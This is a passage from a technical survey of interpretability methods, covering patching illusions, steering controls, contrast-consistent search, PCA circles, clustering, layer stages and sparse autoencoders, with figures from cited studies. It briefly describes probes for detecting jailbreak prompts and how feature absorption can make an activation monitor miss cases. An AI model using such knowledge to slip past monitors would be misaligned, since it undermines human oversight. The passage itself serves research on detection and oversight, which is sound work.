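Like steering, patching can create an activation that the model would never produce, even though it only combines readings that the model does produce. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later component uses it. Later components do use $b$, but it is always 0. So neither number carries information about the concept to the output.

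Now patch along the diagonal, $v$ = (1, 1)/√2, from a source (1, 0) into a base (−1, 0). The two readings are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times $v$:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

This moves $b$ from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if the patch had transferred the concept. Patching $a$ alone or $b$ alone would not have changed the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), and found it in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to", which the model completes with "Mary". The model does this partly by tracking which name came first. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction carrying that information by directly optimising the effect of the patch. They measured the percentage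 by which each patch reduced the gap between the two names' scores. If the reduction is above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The optimised direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. (In this column, the last row covers only what three attention heads known to copy the name can read.) In the MLP, patching the optimised direction closes almost half the gap, although replacing everything in the MLP does not. The MLP has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output and can serve as $a$. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after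 replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Finding an effective direction this way therefore doesn't show that the layer has learned anything relevant.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed the search method, object to the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They also argue that removing the unread part of a direction can make a good direction look bad. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries $x$, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what is left, from $x$ = 5 into $x$ = 1, gives 1.8 instead of 5.

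This result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the vector gives 5, but so does the illusory direction in the same network after the same rescaling. The toy network therefore shows that the test can miss an illusion, which is a different weakness from the one Wu and colleagues describe.

They also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. A change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the gap between two names without affecting behaviour. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2's average gap corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and the patch reduces these to roughly 6.5 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction in one component.

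The two groups agree on most of the facts. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, patches along a single direction succeeded 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to interpret the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two genuine signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch separates them. They find this implausible because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Either way, the MLP direction doesn't carry the information to the output when the model runs normally. Researchers who patch along a direction should therefore also patch the whole component for comparison.

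### Broken models, favoured letters and backup components

A large enough push along a direction will damage the model's output, and the damage can look like success. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blinded raters all recognised the intended emotion in steered text. Steering towards joy kept the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. A study that scored only emotion would have counted both as successes. Researchers can catch this by trying several strengths, scoring coherence separately and including an unrelated task, such as the factual questions Tagliabue and colleagues used. It also helps to report the strength relative to the activation's usual length. In the pain experiments it was about 60%, which is a large push.

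The vector may also just favour a particular word or letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". With these labels, steering raised the target answer's score relative to the alternative by 4.63. They then applied the same vectors after changing the labels so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The letter that had originally marked the target answer still gained 3.00, while the intended meaning lost 0.33. The component of the vector made up of directions that affect the answer letters' scores had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. On another dataset, of moral judgements, steering mostly followed the meaning. Researchers therefore need to check this for each task by relabelling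 the answers and, ideally, testing free text too.

Random vectors are the standard control for a general disturbance, but one isn't enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction, which shifted the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. The direction under study still had a much larger effect, at +23.7 and −17.8 points relative to the random one at the lower strength. Giving the vectors equal length isn't always a fair match either, because a random vector may disturb the output less than a meaningful one. Ferrara therefore rescaled three random directions until they changed the next-token probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%.

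Reversing the vector is another useful check, since general damage to the model shouldn't strengthen a behaviour when the vector is added and weaken it when the vector is subtracted. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), adding a vector for analogies to Gemma-2-9B raised the analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53. Subtracting it on prompts that invite analogies lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41.

When a model writes a long answer, steering can also affect its behaviour through the text it has already written. A model steered toward sadness, for example, writes gloomier words, which become part of its input, and its later behaviour may depend on those words alone. Ferrara controlled for this by giving the steered transcript to the unsteered model. When the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were asked afterwards what had changed, reapplying the steering almost never made them identify the injected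 emotion more often than they did from the transcript alone.

Ablation can understate a component's effect, because later components can compensate for its loss. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup head adds 2.5 only when the first is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by just 0.5. GPT-2 has such backup heads for the task with Mary and John. In their 2025 paper, Makelov and colleagues therefore intervened on whole groups of heads with the same role, including the backups. The equivalent for a direction in the residual stream is to ablate it at every layer, so that later layers can't write it back.

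## What structure appears without labels?

Truth probes and persona vectors are built from examples that someone has already labelled. That doesn't work when nobody knows the right labels, such as when testing whether a model represents a fact that its users don't know. Other methods extract structure from unlabelled activations, but they return a result on almost any data, including noise, so it is hard to tell whether the structure comes from the model's computation, its training text or the method itself.

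### The direction of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA), the method Elman used in 1991, finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. For activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, the first component is the direction $v$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\big)^2.$$

The second component does the same among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

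PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, which needn't match how much those directions matter to the model's computation. Suppose the activations for a set of film reviews consist of two uncorrelated numbers. The first reflects the review's length and has a standard deviation of 3. The second is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, which are equally common. The variances are 9 and 1, so the first component is length, with 90% of the variance. If the model stored sentiment as 4 and −4 instead, its variance would be 16 and the first component would be sentiment. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in Gemma-2-2B, where the first component of early activations mainly tracked word length.

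Contrasting prompts remove much of the unwanted variation. Take each review twice, once followed by "positive" and once by "negative", and subtract one activation from the other. The topic and length are the same in both versions, so they mostly cancel. In the simplest case, the difference for review $i$ is

$$d_i = c + s_i t,$$

where $c$ is the effect of changing the last word, $t$ is a direction for correct answers, and $s_i$ is 1 if "positive" is correct and −1 if it isn't. PCA subtracts the average, which removes $c$, and the first component is then $t$. But this works only if nothing else about the differences varies more from one review to the next.

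### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to identify truth by its logic instead of its variance. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the last word. It then trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise the average over all questions of

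$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and zero for 1 and 0.

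Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, were 67.2% accurate, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. The CCS loss doesn't determine which of the two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They also tried prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the method could recover correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong.

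The argument for CCS was that few properties other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy it. Let $h$ be 1 for the questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The loss is

$$(h - h)^2 + \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0.$$

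The probe's output only has to flip between the two versions. Suppose the prompt mentions that Alice thinks a review is positive. The version ending in "positive" agrees with Alice and the version ending in "negative" doesn't, so a probe for agreement with Alice has zero loss even if Alice is always wrong. Imperfect probes have the same problem. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for the two versions of a question, swapping those outputs reverses its answer but leaves the loss at 0.05.

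The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find such a property in real activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distractions to the prompts and trained each method from 50 random starting points. They mainly used activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they ended each film-review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA, k-means (a clustering method) and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by the random word, and some of the probes did so perfectly.

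The random word can matter even though it is the same in both versions of a prompt. It would cancel if "positive" and "Banana" simply added their own vectors. But if changing "positive" to "negative" moves the activation in a slightly different direction after "Banana" than after "Shed", the difference between those two directions takes the place of $t$ in the formula above.

When the prompt gave Alice's opinion of each review, the methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice answered questions about the topic of a text and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, and they differed from the other half only in their random starting point. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the correct topic. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes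 may not track Alice's beliefs at all, because in the film-review experiment a probe that detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice would give the same results.

Prompt wording matters even when nobody adds "Banana". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally, which shouldn't affect what the model knows. CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more than their accuracies would predict, although PCA doesn't use logical consistency. So most of the success of CCS probably comes from the contrasting prompts and not from the loss. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the remaining problem is that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions,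 but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the information. The unsupervised methods found a different feature that varied more. Adding more rules of logic to the loss might not help, because a model's representation of what someone else believes would obey many of the same rules.

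### Circles

PCA can also reveal shapes that no single direction captures. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the latents that point in similar directions, and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year lay in order around a circle. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the group was active.

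Engels and colleagues distinguish such shapes from pairs of directions by calling a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are dependent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, whereas latitude and longitude might be independent.

A circle suits calendar arithmetic. If day $a$ sits at

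$$\big(\cos(2\pi a/7),\ \sin(2\pi a/7)\big),$$

then adding two days is a turn of two sevenths of the circle, and going past Sunday needs no special rule. To test whether models compute this way, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar prompts about months they scored 125 and 143.

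The researchers fitted a linear map from the first five components at the weekday token to the circle. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. It also usually shifted it more than replacing only the five components. That second comparison is less informative, because replacing only the five components left the rest of the activation at its original values, which could still encode the original day.

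The fitted map is weak evidence of a circle by itself. If the activations depended only on the weekday, they would form seven points, and seven points placed at random in five dimensions would fit a circle with an average R² of 5/6, or 0.83. For twelve months, the average would be 5/11, or 0.45. The circle also appears without any fitting in the first two components at many layers, which is less likely to happen by chance. In another experiment, the researchers moved the activation to points throughout the disc, and Mistral's answers changed with the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

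GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered 8 of the 49 weekday prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. So a model can contain the circle without being able to use it for this arithmetic.

Why would GPT-2 have a circle that doesn't help it? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shape to the training text. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word embeddings. Four seasons are enough to see how. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

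$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

PCA on vectors with these similarities first removes what all four share. The two largest patterns that remain are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), with entries in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn. Each season's entries in the two patterns give its coordinates, which are (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn. These points lie on a circle in the order of the seasons.

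The predicted shapes match those in large language models. The shapes remain even when Karkada and colleagues remove every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to a hidden variable that governs the statistics. For example, the time of year could also affect how often each month appears near "snow" or "beach", and sentences pairing a single month with one of those words would still be in the data. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and derives the circle of fifths from the statistics of musical chords.

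We should therefore expect a circle of months in almost any model trained on ordinary text. PCA also tends to bend any ordered sequence into a curve if the similarity between its members fades gradually with distance. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 arranges the years of the twentieth century in a circle too, though 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900. The evidence that the weekday circle is more than a reflection of the text comes from the interventions on Mistral and Llama.

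### Clusters and regions

Clustering looks for groups of activations instead of directions. The simplest method, k-means, starts with $k$ centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It returns $k$ clusters whatever the data look like. For example, if the points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means with $k = 2$ cuts them in half and puts the centres at 0.25 and 0.75, although there is no gap between the halves.

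Clusters of activations often have a recognisable theme, such as place names or verbs. A shared theme isn't evidence of separate groups, because nearby activations tend to come from similar text, so any small patch of the space will have a theme. If the clustering method creates the boundaries between clusters, they should move when the researcher changes the number of clusters, $k$, or the starting centres. The researcher can also check whether a cluster contains more than repeated uses of one word.

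Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe an activation by the region it falls in and its position within that region:

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions along which activations in that region vary, and $z$ gives the offset along each. For example, a region with centre (10, 0) and only one direction, (0, 1), would describe the activation (10.1, 3) as an offset of 3, leaving 0.1 as noise. The model is called a mixture of factor analysers. Training starts from k-means centres, then adjusts the centres and directions together to maximise the probability of the observed activations.

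Shafran and colleagues fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were broad, such as one covering fiction and film genres, whose internal directions separated fantasy from sitcoms and detective stories. Others were narrow, such as a region for the word "National" whose directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Broad concepts often spanned several regions. Of 670 regions they examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

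They also tested whether intervening on these parts could change one specific variable in a model's computation. They used labels to select the relevant parts, but not to find the regions. The table shows accuracy on Gemma-2-2B, including for a version limited to the centres. The last column shows results for a method that uses labels to search for the directions themselves.

| Variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Regions and offsets | Centres only | Search with labels |
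| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Position of the right option | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

Knowing an activation's region is enough for facts about places, but the offsets carry much of the information about the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. This is evidence that regions and offsets play different roles, and it would be hard to get if the regions were arbitrary. Moving activations towards a region's centre steered the models better than sparse autoencoder latents did in most settings, and roughly doubled the median score on Gemma. Putting the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

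Another comparison is less convincing because it used a different test for each method. Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of their decomposition was interpretable, weighting each part by its size, against 29% for sparse autoencoders. A language model checked whether the description of each autoencoder latent fitted the context, while people judged whether the decomposition's offset placed an activation among similar examples. As with k-means, that is an easy standard to meet.

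A good fit also doesn't show that the model divides its activations into regions, because enough small flat patches can approximate any smooth surface. Increasing the number of regions made many of Gemma's regions narrower, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. The set of regions found therefore depends on both the model and the number of regions the researcher chooses.

### From parallelograms to galaxies

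Li and colleagues studied how a whole dictionary of sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma-2-2B is arranged at three scales. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms, where the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search found mostly noise. They then looked at the model's own activations and found that word length was distorting the shapes. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", so the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern" doesn't match the step from "Austria" to "Vienna".

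They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate known groups relative to the variation within each group. The parallelograms became much clearer. But this method uses labels to select directions that make the groups tighter, so some improvement is guaranteed. A stronger check would be to choose the directions using some word pairs and look for parallelograms in others.

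At the middle scale, they grouped latents that were often active in the same stretch of 256 tokens, without using the latents' directions. Latents that were active together also tended to point in similar directions. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. The groups matched the directions 954 standard deviations better than shuffled groups did, and a classifier predicting a latent's group from its direction scored 74 standard deviations above its random control.

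These numbers rule out chance, but few people would expect the directions to be random. Latents that are active on similar text help reconstruct similar activations, so their directions should be related whether or not the model has specialised regions. To test whether co-occurrence alone explains the groups, one could train an autoencoder on artificial activations with the same pattern of co-occurrence and no other structure, and see whether equally clear groups appear.

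At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the cloud of latents with a round Gaussian cloud, which is equally wide in every direction. The latents' variance instead fell from one component to the next, roughly as a power law. The decline was steepest in the middle layers, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer components. But the variance of the activations themselves declined much less steeply, so the shape may reflect the dictionary more than the model. They do not settle the origin of any of the three structures.

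### Do layers form stages?

Structure can also appear across layers. Li and colleagues summarise two older views of how representations change with depth. In the first, called iterative inference, each layer slightly refines the same estimate. In the second, information moves through a circuit in discrete steps, and representations change cleanly between them. Vocabulary lenses give some evidence for each view. Llama-2's switch from English to Chinese words looks like separate stages, but a tuned lens trained for one layer also works on neighbouring layers, which suggests gradual change.

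Comparing activations at two layers directly is difficult because the layers may use different coordinates. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing relationships. For each layer, one makes a table of the similarities between every pair of items, then subtracts the row and column averages so that only relative similarity counts. If the resulting tables are $K$ and $L$,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

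A value of 1 means the items have the same arrangement at both layers, apart from rotation and overall size. In the earlier example with swapped coordinates, the vectors for "cat", "dog" and "car" were (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) before the swap and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) after it. Each pair has the same dot product in both layers, so CKA is 1.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses CKA to compare the J-lens vectors, rather than the activations themselves, at each pair of layers. The resulting grid has three blocks of similar layers: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block and a small block near the output. The paper places the middle block, its proposed workspace, from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the model.

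Separate stages appear in the grid as squares, with high similarity inside each square and a sudden drop at its edge. If the vectors changed at a steady rate, the grid would instead show a bright diagonal that faded evenly on both sides. The difference can be hard to see in practice. The paper plots only some of the layers and acknowledges that this makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. It also reports that the change is more gradual in some models.

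The lens itself could also produce the outer blocks. Near the output, the averaged Jacobian approaches the identity matrix, so the J-lens vectors must approach the rows of the unembedding. Some kind of late block is therefore almost inevitable. In the early layers, the J-lens may fail, as the R-lens results suggest. The paper reports four other measurements that change at similar depths, such as how long the same top token persists across positions. All four depend on the J-lens, so they would share its errors.

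In the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Squares appeared again but were "less clean", and the middle block looked like two or three overlapping bands, for four or five in total. Nanda's team fitted the lens to 25 prompts instead of 1,000, so part of this may be noise, but real differences between the models may also contribute. The replication supports some grouping of layers but not a universal division into three.

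The best evidence for the first boundary comes from an experiment in which the main measurement doesn't use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries,

$$(1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the line from its value for pure $B$ to its value for pure $A$. In early layers, it moved roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38 (on the same percentage scale), it stayed close to one end and then jumped to the other as $\alpha$ passed a threshold.

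In Claude, the jump stays about equally sharp from layer 38 onwards. Gradual refinement could produce something similar, but the response would then grow steeper with depth as each layer pushed the activation slightly towards the nearer country. Layer 38 also matches the depth of the first boundary found with the J-lens, so that boundary is unlikely to be only an artefact of the lens. The experiment covers only country names, and it gives no comparable support for the boundary near the output.

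## Do learned dictionaries or single neurons give a better inventory?

PCA and clustering pick out a few prominent directions or groups. An inventory would list every concept active in an activation and how strongly each one is active. The two main candidates for its entries are directions from a dictionary that a second network learns from the model's activations, and the model's own neurons, which are the hidden units inside its MLPs. Much of the field had set neurons aside as too muddled to interpret, but several groups returned to them in late 2026.

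### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list. The first half, the encoder, computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e).$$

Each row of $W_e$ is a direction, so each entry of $f$ starts out as a dot product plus a constant, much like the score of a linear probe. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with 0. The second half, the decoder, has a direction $d_i$ of length 1 for each entry and adds these up in proportion to the entries' strengths:

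$$x' = b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

A latent is one entry of this dictionary, with its direction and its strength. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\|x - x'\|^2 + c\,\|f\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a constant $c$ that reflects how much the researcher values having few active latents.

For example, the encoder and decoder could both use the three directions 120 degrees apart from the earlier example of superposition, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with the constants $b$ and $b_e$ set to zero. The activation (2, 0) has dot products of 2, −1 and −1 with these directions, so $f$ = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0). With $c$ = 0.4, the loss is 0 + 0.8 = 0.8. Lowering the first strength to 1.8 would reduce the loss to 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, so training pushes strengths below their true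 values. Later designs avoid this by penalising the number of active latents instead of their strength (JumpReLU), or by keeping only the $k$ strongest (TopK).

Much of the interest in SAEs goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023), which studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken's team trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from this layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and argued that the typical latent was interpretable.

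They chose a fairly weak method because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself couldn't access. They took no position on whether models really consist of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description. They also looked for an easily measured number for judging whether an SAE was working, but found nothing satisfactory.

### How latents get their labels

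Latents have no labels after training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe the usual labelling procedure in research notes from 2025. A language model reads passages where the latent is very active, less active or inactive, and writes a description of what activates it. A model then estimates the latent's activity on new passages, and the latent's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and its actual activity.

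Averaging these scores over the dictionary can be misleading. Suppose 15,000 latents each respond to one pair of words, and another 1,000 fire in no recognisable pattern but account for nearly all the reconstruction. The average score would be very high, even though a typical activation would consist almost entirely of latents nobody can interpret. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active.

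Individual labels can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent that identified Italian examples almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989) but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Even a good label shows only that the latent has a describable pattern, since researchers have also obtained interpretable latents from networks with random weights.

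### Dictionary size and the grain of the inventory

Suppose a model represents "Paris" as the sum of a "French" direction, (1, 0), and a "city" direction, (0, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction rebuilds the "Paris" activation, (1, 1), using two strengths of 1, for a penalty of $2c$. A single "French city" latent along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the same activation with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41c$. If the dictionary has room, training will favour adding that latent, even though the model in this example has no separate "French city" direction.

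In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent from a smaller one. The researcher chooses the number of entries, and so largely decides whether the inventory lists "French" or "French cities", "French wine" and "French grammar". The broad latent may remain but fail to activate on some examples it should cover, which researchers call feature absorption. For example, if the "French cities" latent activates on "Paris" in place of the "French" latent, a monitor that relies on the "French" latent will miss that case.

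Kantamneni's team found a latent with a narrower meaning than its label suggested. The latent came from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma-2-9B and was labelled as mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations. The team also had the phrase translated into 15 languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

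No dictionary size is clearly the right one. Across many datasets, size made little difference to how well probes built from latents worked, and allowing more latents to be active at once helped more. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which consist of nested dictionaries trained so that the smaller ones also reconstruct the activation by themselves. These seem to reduce absorption substantially.

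Some latents have the opposite problem and are active too often. Both JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries contain dense latents, which are active on more than about 10% of tokens and often have no clear meaning. The usual penalty on the number of active latents doesn't discourage them, because it depends only on how often latents are active in total. One latent active on 50% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as fifty latents active on 1% each.

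The Google DeepMind team added a second penalty term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In its simplest form, the penalty for a latent with frequency $p$ is $p + p^2/0.1$. The penalty for the dense latent is now 3, while the total for the fifty rare ones is 0.55. This change removed most of the dense latents and slightly increased reconstruction error, and the frequency-weighted interpretability scores stayed the same or improved. The dense latents may still have been meaningful, because a model presumably represents some things on nearly every token, such as the language of the text, and a method that assumes every concept is rare will describe those badly.

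The loss also treats tokens as independent examples, so shuffling the recorded activations across documents wouldn't change the SAE's training objective. A topic or a speaker can persist for hundreds of tokens, but the loss doesn't favor latents that stay active throughout a passage over latents that respond to single words. An SAE can still learn persistent latents if the information is present at each token.

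### Three tests against simple baselines

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with tasks that people already care about. Smith and colleagues tested this on detecting harmful requests. They expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals, and the test set used jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the test prompts.

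Probes on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the reverse of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE had also lost relevant information, since a linear probe on its reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one on the original activations. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

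If a linear probe already solves a task almost perfectly, SAEs can do worse on it but have almost no room to do better. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore included many hard tasks among the 113 yes-no classification tasks they tested, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. They trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose activations differed most between the two classes, and trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the raw activations.

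For each dataset, the team picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Separating selection from testing was a good choice, because picking the best of many SAEs by test score would overstate their performance. With plenty of data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered average performance. Adding them brought no meaningful gain with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In head-to-head comparisons, SAE probes showed no advantage when the team corrupted labels at random, and they often did worse on eight datasets with altered test prompts.

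An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum activation over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni's team made this change, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probe still used only the last token. When they also gave it a learned way to weight the tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. Its 500 concepts came from the labels of existing SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, a language model wrote passages that expressed it, and the supervised methods had 144 training examples. The evaluation included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for showing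 the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
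| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

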